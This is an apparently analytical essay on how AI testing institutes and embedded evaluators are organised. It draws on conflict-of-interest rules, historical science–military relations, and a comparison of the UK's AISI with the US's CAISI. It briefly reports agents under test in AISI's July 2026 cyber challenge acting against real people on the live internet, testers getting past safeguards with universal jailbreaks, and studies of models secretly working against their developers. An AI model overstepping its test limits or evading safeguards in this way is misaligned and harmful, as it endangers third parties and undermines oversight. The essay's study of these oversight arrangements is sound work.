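Keeping testers away from the models of a company they own shares in is not enough, because a tester who owns part of Anthropic could also gain from a bad report on OpenAI. The institute should normally require testers to sell their shares in any frontier developer. American tax law makes this easier for regular federal employees, who can often defer the capital gains tax when an ethics official requires a sale. Private shares can still be hard to sell quickly, and their owners may have to do other work until they find a buyer.

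Past jobs and grants call for more flexibility. Someone who left a company last month could explain how its systems work while others score the test and write the conclusions. American law already lets agencies grant conflict-of-interest waivers for some advisory committees if the need for a person's expertise outweighs the conflict. If an agency published its reasons for each waiver, outsiders could judge whether it was granting them too freely.

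### Evaluators inside the companies

Several AI companies have started to let outside evaluators work inside them. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit "embedded evaluators" with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators can watch a model's training and question staff, so they may find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. So far they have come from private organisations, though a government could ask for similar access.

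The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, citing unnamed sources, reported that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information rather than approve whole reports. The companies also feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once.

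Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator raised a conflict of interest. It named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and agreed to pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

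On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started working at the company on stricter terms, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk researchers. Anthropic can redact passages in narrow categories agreed in advance, but it can't veto a report, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. METR keeps the work separate from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

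OpenAI announced four narrower arrangements on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is sending six people for four months. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, has a six-week pilot. METR will study one large training run, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor training. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

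| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data or legally privileged messages, and restricted access to model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff the team can interview |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results about internal-only models |
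| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. The evaluators can see some of the material that the company's researchers see, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and chooses whom they can talk to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the projects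 checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe restrictions essential. Such disclosures give readers a reason to be cautious about a reassuring report, but they can't help if the evaluators never meet the employee who knows about a problem.

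Employees may also hesitate to share bad news after OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, which chooses them and has legal power to demand records. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and American law would not stop the company from ending the arrangement.

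## Relations with the armed forces and intelligence agencies

An AI testing institute needs help from military and intelligence officials because they know which attacks hostile states are attempting. Many civilian researchers have worked with the armed forces since the Second World War, and the two groups have usually quarrelled over the same few issues.

Academic researchers and military or intelligence officials disagree about who chooses the questions. An officer may want to know whether a model could help with a planned operation, while a researcher thinks it more urgent to find out whether the model cheats on its tests. They also disagree about who can give researchers orders or move them to other work. Security rules can stop two people from discussing a problem they are both trying to solve. Some researchers also object to what the government does with their results, even if they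 get on well with the officials who requested the work.

### Officers or civilians at Los Alamos

General Groves wanted the scientists at Los Alamos, the new atomic bomb laboratory in New Mexico, to serve as Army officers. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, agreed at first. But many of the physicists he needed were civilians working for universities under contracts with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and they did not want to join the Army.

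The dispute came to a head on 30 January 1943, when Oppenheimer met four physicists at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. Seidel describes the meeting in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*. Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist working on radar at MIT, asked who would have final authority over the laboratory. The physicists took some time to get the answer out of Oppenheimer, and Bacher recalled that the answer horrified them. Isidor Rabi, the deputy director of MIT's radar laboratory, agreed with Bacher that the plan had to change.

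They argued that Army control would cause friction and damage morale. Their main objection was that the whole laboratory would have to follow a superior officer's orders on any question, and the scientists would lose control of the science. Bacher and his Cornell colleague Hans Bethe had already worked with Army officers on radar, and both thought military rules too inflexible for this kind of research.

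The physicists were in a strong position because radar and other war projects had already taken many of the people Oppenheimer wanted. He warned James Conant, who oversaw the atomic work for OSRD, that the laboratory would lose the MIT group if the Army did not give way, and that others who had agreed to come might change their minds.

The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* of 25 February 1943 set out a compromise. Oppenheimer's laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis" during its first period of experiments, under a contract between the War Department and the University of California. The scientists and engineers would become officers once the work reached large and dangerous experiments, but not before 1 January 1944. Nobody who came as a civilian had to accept a commission.

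The letter also divided authority on the site. Oppenheimer ran the scientific work and was responsible for secrecy among the civilians and their families. A military commander, who reported to Groves, was responsible for the soldiers, housing and guards, though the guards were there to enforce the secrecy precautions that Oppenheimer considered necessary. Both men ultimately answered to a committee of two military representatives and two civilian science administrators, chaired by Vannevar Bush.

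Oppenheimer was allowed to show the letter to people he was trying to recruit, and he took it around the country. Bacher came to run experimental physics, but handed in a resignation that would take effect on the day the laboratory became military. The laboratory never became military, and Groves did not raise the matter again. Soldiers worked at Los Alamos, but the civilian scientists never had to become officers.

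The compromise did not win over everyone. Oppenheimer recruited only 15 of the 33 physicists he wanted. Universities or laboratories would not release some of the others, so the figures don't show how many the Army's plan put off. Rabi stayed at MIT and helped as a consultant. In notes of a March 1943 meeting, which Los Alamos National Laboratory published 40 years later, Oppenheimer reported that Rabi had offered half his time free of charge. Rabi also objected to the project's purpose, which civilian status could not change, because he did not want a weapon of mass destruction to be the culmination of three centuries of physics.

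### Condon's resignation and the weekly colloquium

Groves protected the bomb project through compartmentation, giving each cleared person only the part of the secret their task required. Scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew about their own work but not one another's, and production workers did not know what they were making. Groves wanted the same rule inside Los Alamos.

Edward Condon, a physicist from the electrical company Westinghouse, resigned on 26 April 1943 after only a few weeks as Oppenheimer's deputy. According to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, he wrote to Oppenheimer that the policy left Oppenheimer doing a very difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back". Condon believed that Los Alamos could not coordinate with the rest of the project if its staff could not talk to the people there. Oppenheimer never found a proper replacement for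 him.

Condon gave a longer list of reasons for resigning in Weiner's *Edward Condon* (1968), an interview for the American Institute of Physics. Westinghouse wanted him back for its radar work. The site was short of water and power, and the staff had to buy equipment through an office in Los Angeles. There was no high school for his daughter, and he understood that Groves expected everyone to stay inside the fence until six months after the war. He also disliked the idea of living under military discipline. Twenty-five years later, he could not say which reason had been decisive. His letter is better evidence of his thinking at the time, but people often resign over a principle when they are also unhappy about other things.

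Compartmentation caused practical problems. John Manley, an experimental physicist at Los Alamos, complained to Groves that he could not sensibly divide a small quantity of plutonium among several experiments without knowing when more would arrive and how much. He had to send Groves a list of questions because Groves would not allow a regular liaison with the production site.

The rule could also be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled visiting the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers were storing uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The officers in charge knew roughly how much metal a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount is hazardous in water, because water slows neutrons. Oppenheimer insisted that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless Feynman could explain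 this to the staff. After he did, the staff changed how they worked.

Oppenheimer got his way on the most important point, which was letting scientists inside Los Alamos discuss their work with each other. In May 1943, at Bethe's suggestion, he started a weekly colloquium for the scientific staff on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the project would see better why they had to keep it secret. Groves allowed the meetings for the sake of morale but banned discussion of production schedules or work at other laboratories.

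Oppenheimer took secrecy seriously. He had told colleagues in March, "If we muff it, we will get clamped down on so completely" that many would leave, and he asked Groves for an Army intelligence officer. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes Oppenheimer's written information policy of June 1943 as an attempt at a middle ground between the free exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's strict separation. Secrecy toward outsiders remained tight, but people inside the laboratory could talk to one another.

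Historians usually regard the colloquium as a success, but there was no similar laboratory without one to compare. David Hawkins, who wrote the laboratory's official history, thought the colloquium's main value was the sense of common effort rather than the information people learned. Its openness also helped Klaus Fuchs, a spy among the scientists. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, has some sympathy for General Groves, who saw that the scientists were only one of many parts of the project that had to succeed. A leak could have endangered the factories as well as the laboratory.

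By 1945 some of the scientists had become more worried about how the government would use the bomb. Leo Szilard circulated a petition against its use on Japan. Edward Teller declined to sign, telling Szilard he did not think it was his place to decide how the military used the weapon. The petition had no effect. The scientists had won control over how they worked, but this gave them no say in how the bomb was used.

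### Scientists at military headquarters

Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, British scientists wanted to get closer to the military. They were developing operational research, the scientific study of real military operations, and needed commanders to show them combat records and listen to their advice.

The physicist Patrick Blackett became scientific adviser to the head of the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command in March 1941, and its operational research section followed in June. In a paper that year, Blackett argued that scientists should work at headquarters, where they could see the data and learn what officers needed. His section included physicists, mathematicians, communications experts and biologists, according to Lancaster University's history of the work. Few of them knew much about aircraft or submarines when they arrived.

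The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) stresses that operational research sections were part of each command's headquarters and that many results came from scientists and officers working together. The scientists stayed civilians at home but wore uniforms and held honorary commissions overseas. The overseas arrangement seems to have caused much less trouble than the Army's plan to commission the scientists at Los Alamos, who had objected more to the chain of command than to the uniforms.

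One early study dealt with depth charges, the bombs that aircraft dropped on submarines. Crews were setting them to explode at about 100 feet, too deep to destroy a submarine on the surface. A bigger charge was impractical because the force of the explosion fell off too quickly with distance. Coastal Command's scientists pointed out that an aircraft could rarely locate a submarine that had already dived deep, so it made more sense to aim at those near the surface. The command reduced the setting in stages to 25 feet, and more attacks succeeded, though better aircraft, explosives and radar also helped.

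The Admiralty preferred small convoys because it thought large ones were harder to protect. In a later study, Blackett, who had moved to the Admiralty in January 1942, and his colleagues compared past losses. Convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5 per cent of them, and convoys averaging 54 had lost 1.1 per cent. That is about 0.8 ships lost from each small convoy and 0.6 from each large one, so the number of sinkings per convoy hardly depended on size.

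Large convoys might have sailed on safer routes, so the scientists examined whether size itself protected them. They found that submarines were about as likely to spot a small convoy as a large one. A submarine's chance of getting past the escorts depended on how closely they were spaced around the convoy's edge, which grows more slowly than the number of ships inside it. A submarine that got through had more targets than it could attack, whatever the convoy's size. The Admiralty began to sail larger convoys in 1943.

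Nobody in the Navy had assigned the convoy problem. Blackett, quoted in an article published by the Naval Submarine League, held that the research groups found the vital problems themselves in most of the important cases. He had an interest in saying so, but the convoy study supports him, since the officers believed they already knew the answer. AI testers will need similar freedom to choose problems, and access to records of real cyber attacks, which companies and intelligence agencies tend to keep to themselves.

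Advisers who worked at headquarters could still fail to influence the commander. The physicist Freeman Dyson worked in the operational research section of Bomber Command, and later wrote that the section's chief avoided telling the commander anything unwelcome. Dyson believed that bombers would be faster and lose fewer men if the air force removed their gun turrets, but the proposal was never adopted or tested. His memoir is only one man's view, but it suggests that an adviser's independence depends heavily on the section's leader and on the commander who receives the advice.

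### MIT and the Instrumentation Laboratory

After the Second World War, many American universities kept large laboratories that worked mainly for the military. The Vietnam War turned students and some professors against this work. At MIT, protests focused on the Instrumentation Laboratory, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper had founded. The laboratory designed the guidance computer for the Apollo Moon landings and guidance systems for the Navy's nuclear missiles.

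The protesters demanded that the laboratory stop working on weapons. In 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel of professors and students, chaired by William Pounds, to review the laboratory. The panel wanted MIT to keep it, move it gradually towards civilian problems and set up a committee to examine new projects. In November, police cleared demonstrators who were blocking one of the laboratory's buildings.

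The panel's plan depended on replacing military customers with civilian ones, but there were not enough civilian customers. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the laboratory, by then named after Draper. It became an independent nonprofit in 1973, kept most of its staff and continued to design missile guidance. MIT kept its other big defence laboratory, Lincoln, which was farther from the campus and did less work on particular weapons.

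The separation made MIT's campus quieter, but the weapons work that the protesters had wanted to end continued next door. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who served on the panel, later said he would have preferred to keep the laboratory at MIT, where people could see and argue about its work. Draper's staff had opposed the split because they valued their links with the university's students and professors.

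Stanford separated from the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and many campuses have since barred or limited classified research. A government that wants a professor's help with secret AI tests therefore often has to provide a laboratory elsewhere. This arrangement protects students and foreign colleagues from security rules, but the professor has to travel between two workplaces and cannot use the secret work in teaching.

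### Google staff and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology, and most of its staff learned of this only in early 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asking him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building technology for warfare. About a dozen employees reportedly resigned.

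Google had argued that the system only flagged images for humans to review and was not a weapon. The staff replied that the military could use the same technology to choose targets, and that Google could not control this once it handed the work over.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would let its Maven contract expire the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it continued to seek other military work. The employees had won most of what they asked for, but the Pentagon hired other companies and Maven grew. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons. A company can change such a policy at any time, and researchers who joined because of the pledge had no contract that required Google to keep it.

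The protest shows that skilled staff can force a company to give up a military project when they are hard to replace and willing to embarrass it. But it does not establish that most AI researchers refuse defence work, because only a small share of Google's workforce signed, and colleagues who disagreed had little reason to say so publicly.

### The Alan Turing Institute

In Britain, the government put pressure on the Alan Turing Institute, a charity that depended on it for money. The institute, founded in 2015, researched subjects from health to the environment and did some work for the defence and security services. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to its chairman, Doug Gurr, asking that it focus on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that Britain would not have to rely on other countries for. He also asked for leaders with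 relevant experience and indicated that the government might review the institute's long-term funding, which included a £100 million grant over five years.

The institute agreed to step up its defence work. In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was in danger of collapse, and accused its leaders of mismanagement. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would leave. By June 2026 the institute was advertising for an engineer who could qualify for Developed Vetting.

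It is unclear how much of the staff's unhappiness came from the turn to defence. More than 90 staff had signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership in December 2024, months before Kyle wrote, and the institute was already closing projects and cutting jobs. But a researcher who had joined to study hospital data could reasonably feel that the terms of the job had changed. The government could have paid for a new defence centre and left existing staff where they were, although this would have cost more and taken longer.

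Kyle also had a case, because Britain's national AI institute was spending public money on a wide range of projects and critics in the field had complained for years that it lacked direction. A government may decide that defence matters more than it used to, but the institute's experience suggests that changing an existing body's purpose can be harder on its staff than asking them to join a defence project from the start.

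### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was willing to work for the military but wanted to limit how the military used Claude. In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The contract's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that could select and attack targets with no human involved.

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose. It argued that laws and military policy already restricted the uses Anthropic objected to, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a commander's decisions. Anthropic replied that AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that the law had not kept up with AI, which can combine scattered information that the government may legally buy into a detailed picture of someone's life.

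Anthropic refused to accept the Pentagon's demands by the deadline of 27 February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could keep its technology out of military contracts. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported that at the start of May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies, not including Anthropic, to put their models on its classified networks.

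The dispute also affected staff outside Anthropic. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline, and its head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal. At CAISI, Collin Burns lost his job as director within a week of starting. NDTV noted that reports at the time attributed this to his earlier work at Anthropic, though the evidence comes from unnamed sources.

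For a testing institute, the loss of Burns may be the most worrying part. The quarrel was about how the military could use Claude, not how CAISI tested it. In June the government also blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks on national security grounds, and lifted the ban after the commerce secretary said the company had dealt with the concerns. Officials may have had good technical reasons, but when a government is fighting a company in court and also judging whether its models are safe, outsiders can't easily tell a safety decision from a punishment without seeing the evidence.

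### The NSA wants access to every model

The June 2026 executive order gave the NSA more influence over AI testing at a time when CAISI was losing directors. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency was talking to developers about "access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing scheme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

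According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, Kosiba did not confirm that any company had given the NSA an unreleased model. Access to a model might mean using it on the company's own service, running it on government computers or using it to test the security of classified networks.

Kosiba was talking about buying AI as well as testing it. A separate presidential directive in June had required defence and intelligence agencies to get the best models to their staff quickly. In September the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI would let analysts finish tasks that now take days or weeks in much less time (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The agency will therefore be a customer of the companies whose models it tests.

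Intelligence officials also gained influence at the White House in October, when the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over its AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The portfolio covers much domestic technology and economic policy as well as security.

### The case for and against an intelligence agency in charge

The NSA has resources for AI testing that a new civilian institute lacks. Its staff already hold clearances, so they could start a secret test immediately. It has secure computers and long experience of running them. It also knows how foreign hackers work, because it watches them and defends government networks against them. CAISI, by contrast, has far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the big technology companies, as Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji pointed out in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and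 xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026).

Agencies that regularly attack computer networks can also judge evaluation results well, because their experts know whether an attack that worked in a simulation would fool a competent defender. These experts have a reason to measure a model's abilities accurately, since they may have to rely on the model themselves.

A problem arises after the test if a model has found an unknown software flaw. The NSA could tell the software's owner, which would protect everyone who uses it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The government has a process for weighing these choices, but the public sees little of it. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in 2017. Other hackers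 then built it into the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

The NSA also has an awkward history with NIST, which houses CAISI. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had helped write. Researchers soon noticed that whoever chose certain numbers in it could have built in a back door. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. NIST's cryptographers had relied on the NSA's greater expertise, and a civilian testing centre that depends on the NSA for its test questions could end up in the same position.

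The NSA would also have trouble recruiting, because the clearance rules would exclude many young AI researchers and others would refuse to work for a spy agency. Foreign companies and governments may trust its conclusions less. These objections are reasons for someone else to choose the questions and publish the results, but not for keeping the NSA out of testing, since a civilian institute would judge cyber threats poorly without it.

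In Britain, scientists can work on open problems at the AI Security Institute (AISI) without joining an intelligence agency. AISI is a civilian body that leads its own tests and publishes many of them, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. This arrangement has not removed all suspicion, and when AISI changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025, some researchers feared it would drop subjects such as bias.

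### Which arrangements reduced friction

Written rules about authority helped most when they were specific and recruits could read them before joining. A physicist could learn from the letter Oppenheimer carried who would run the science, who would run the guards and whether he could ever be forced into uniform. A similar letter for AI testers could state who chooses the tests, who receives the results and whether researchers may decline work on offensive tools without losing their jobs. Bacher's advance resignation gave Groves a further reason to keep the promise, because he would lose Bacher if he broke it.

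The evidence for this is good but narrow. The letter and the names of the scientists who came are on record, and Bacher stated his conditions clearly. But the scientists also feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and most of them would probably have accepted worse terms. Groves kept his promise partly because he never needed to break it. AI researchers who dislike an institute's terms, by contrast, can take a better-paid job at a company.

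Direct access to a senior decision-maker also worked well, at least where that person wanted to hear bad news. Coastal Command and the Admiralty gave civilians real data and acted on their findings. The convoy figures are the strongest evidence in these cases because they can be checked against losses at sea, but they show that the advice was sound, not that the working relationship made it so. Bomber Command had the same kind of civilian section and, if Dyson was right, got less from it.

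Separate institutions are better at protecting people who want nothing to do with weapons. Once MIT and Draper separated, MIT's students and professors no longer shared a university with missile designers, and nobody had to give up a career. A government could likewise keep a civilian testing team apart from the officials who build hacking tools, with different managers and a written rule on which results pass between them. CAISI's taskforce, by contrast, is meant to pass findings to defence and intelligence agencies. Some sharing is sensible because those agencies have to defend against the same models, but researchers should know about it before they sign up.

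Promises about how the military will use a technology have been the least durable. Google's lasted less than seven years, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over its limits on military use. This evidence comes from a few well-known disputes, and projects that run smoothly rarely make the news, so it probably makes relations look worse than they usually are. Nobody has published a survey of how many AI researchers would turn down a government testing job because of its links to the military.

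## The British and American AI testing institutes

Britain launched its AI testing institute on 2 November 2023, a day after the United States announced one. Both were small units inside a government department, and neither had the legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Three years later the British institute, AISI, was briefing the prime minister and publishing its tests, while the American one, CAISI, had stopped publishing and had no permanent director. Because the two began so alike, comparing them is a fair but small test of which choices mattered.

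### The Frontier AI Taskforce

AISI grew out of a temporary taskforce on the most capable AI models, for which Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million in April 2023. It was soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers copied the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, whose chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reported to the prime minister and ordered COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the AI taskforce, and he also had a direct line to the prime minister.

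Hogarth knew many of the researchers he wanted, had money before he had a detailed plan, and could take a dispute with another department straight to Sunak. He needed these advantages because the department employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. Vannevar Bush had started similarly in 1940, with early money, good contacts and the president's support.

The Vaccine Taskforce was an imperfect model, however, because Hogarth's team could produce only findings, which nobody had a duty to act on. Bingham, by contrast, had vaccines to buy, a medicines regulator to approve them and a health service to give them to patients.

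The government turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute after four months, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Hogarth stayed on as chair and kept his outside advisory board. Sunak promised to fund the work for the rest of the decade. He later defended the design in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a republished New York Times article, arguing that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

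The institute's original remit covered risks from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Labour ministers narrowed it in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said AISI would concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work alongside the Home Office, and the institute would have closer links to the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted the institute's work would not change.

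### AISI's money, leaders and legal position

AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public supercomputers. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the government granted it £240 million in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at the present rate. With several years of secure funding, a team can offer stable jobs and spend five months building a test network.

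More money may come from the November 2026 Budget, which set aside another £500 million to be shared between testing frontier models, AI cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives no separate figure for AISI.

AISI has changed directors more often than its reputation for stability suggests. In mid-2026 it had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By early September the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and by the end of November he shared the role with Nate Burnikell. Other senior people provided some continuity. Hogarth was still chair at mid-year, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September.

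It is less clear which department AISI now belongs to. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table and posts in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 30 November, AISI's website still placed it in the old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But AISI's main link to ministers now seems to be the Cabinet Office, which announced Leung's promotion in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) and answers journalists' questions about the institute.

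AISI is a directorate, which is part of a ministry and not a separate legal body, so ministers can rename, merge or close it without a vote in Parliament. In November 2024 Kyle said that the government would legislate to make developers' testing promises binding and give the institute more independence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that two years later AISI still had no power to demand a model from a developer.

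Ministers have also chosen not to make AISI a regulator. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government prefers to regulate most AI where people use it, and that AISI's job is to supply evidence. Developers are probably more willing to cooperate because AISI can't fine them for what it finds, but they can also decline to take part.

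### What AISI has produced

By April 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models, or about one a month since its launch. Narayan says its findings have led developers to change models before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. It is less clear how many of these faults the developers would have found themselves.

AISI's most useful product may be its record of change over time, because a minister who saw only a developer's launch announcement would struggle to compare one year's models with the next. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests, found that models completed fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 but about half in 2025. On software tasks that take a person an hour, their success rate rose from below 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

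The same report also describes stronger safeguards. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The testers still got past the safeguards on every system they tested. In 2026 they needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. These times depend on the skill of AISI's team as well as the strength of the safeguards, so they are a better guide to the trend than to how long a criminal would take.

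AISI can also work quickly. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it was the only government body outside the United States with access. A team that had to hire its testers or build its network after receiving a model could not have published so soon.

In 2026 AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that restricts a dangerous closed model can therefore expect only a few months before anyone can download a similar one.

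Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. This is a sign of AISI's influence but weak evidence about the quality of its tests, because governments also copy one another for prestige.

AISI's worst known failure came in its July 2026 cyber challenge, when agents under test acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI disclosed this itself in August, but it also investigated itself, and no outside inspector was responsible for checking its test networks beforehand.

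### The American hold on new models

AISI depends on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, and in September 2026 the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham about this in the House of Commons. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*).

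Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos Preview, unless American agencies had already finished testing it. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

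The Trump administration reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the request and the restoration of access, but that is the time between two newspaper reports. The interruption may have lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier in September.

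AISI usually tests one model a month, so a 17-day hold would have delayed one test at most. The hold mattered more because it showed that another government could use a request with no published legal basis to interrupt relationships that British officials had spent three years building with the companies.

Critics of the voluntary system cited the missing model as evidence against it. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would have given AISI a stronger claim to Mythos 5.1. But it would not have guaranteed that AISI received the model on time, because a British law could not easily force an American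 company to defy the US government, and the company might release the model in Britain later.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for private testing firms and study problems such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. They also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly and say it should avoid becoming a research funder. AISI already gives grants for alignment research, so following that advice would mean giving them up.

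### Complaints from Parliament

Kyle promised in 2025 to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about AISI's work, but some MPs have found the institute hard to reach. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the future of work. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained on 7 September that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months, and had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He told de Zoete that public institutions should not treat Parliament in this way.

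This may have been poor scheduling in a summer when the prime minister, the director and the department all changed, but it still shows a weakness in AISI's design. Although the institute has close contact with Downing Street and the developers, no law requires it to report to Parliament on a fixed schedule, so a committee has to ask it for information.

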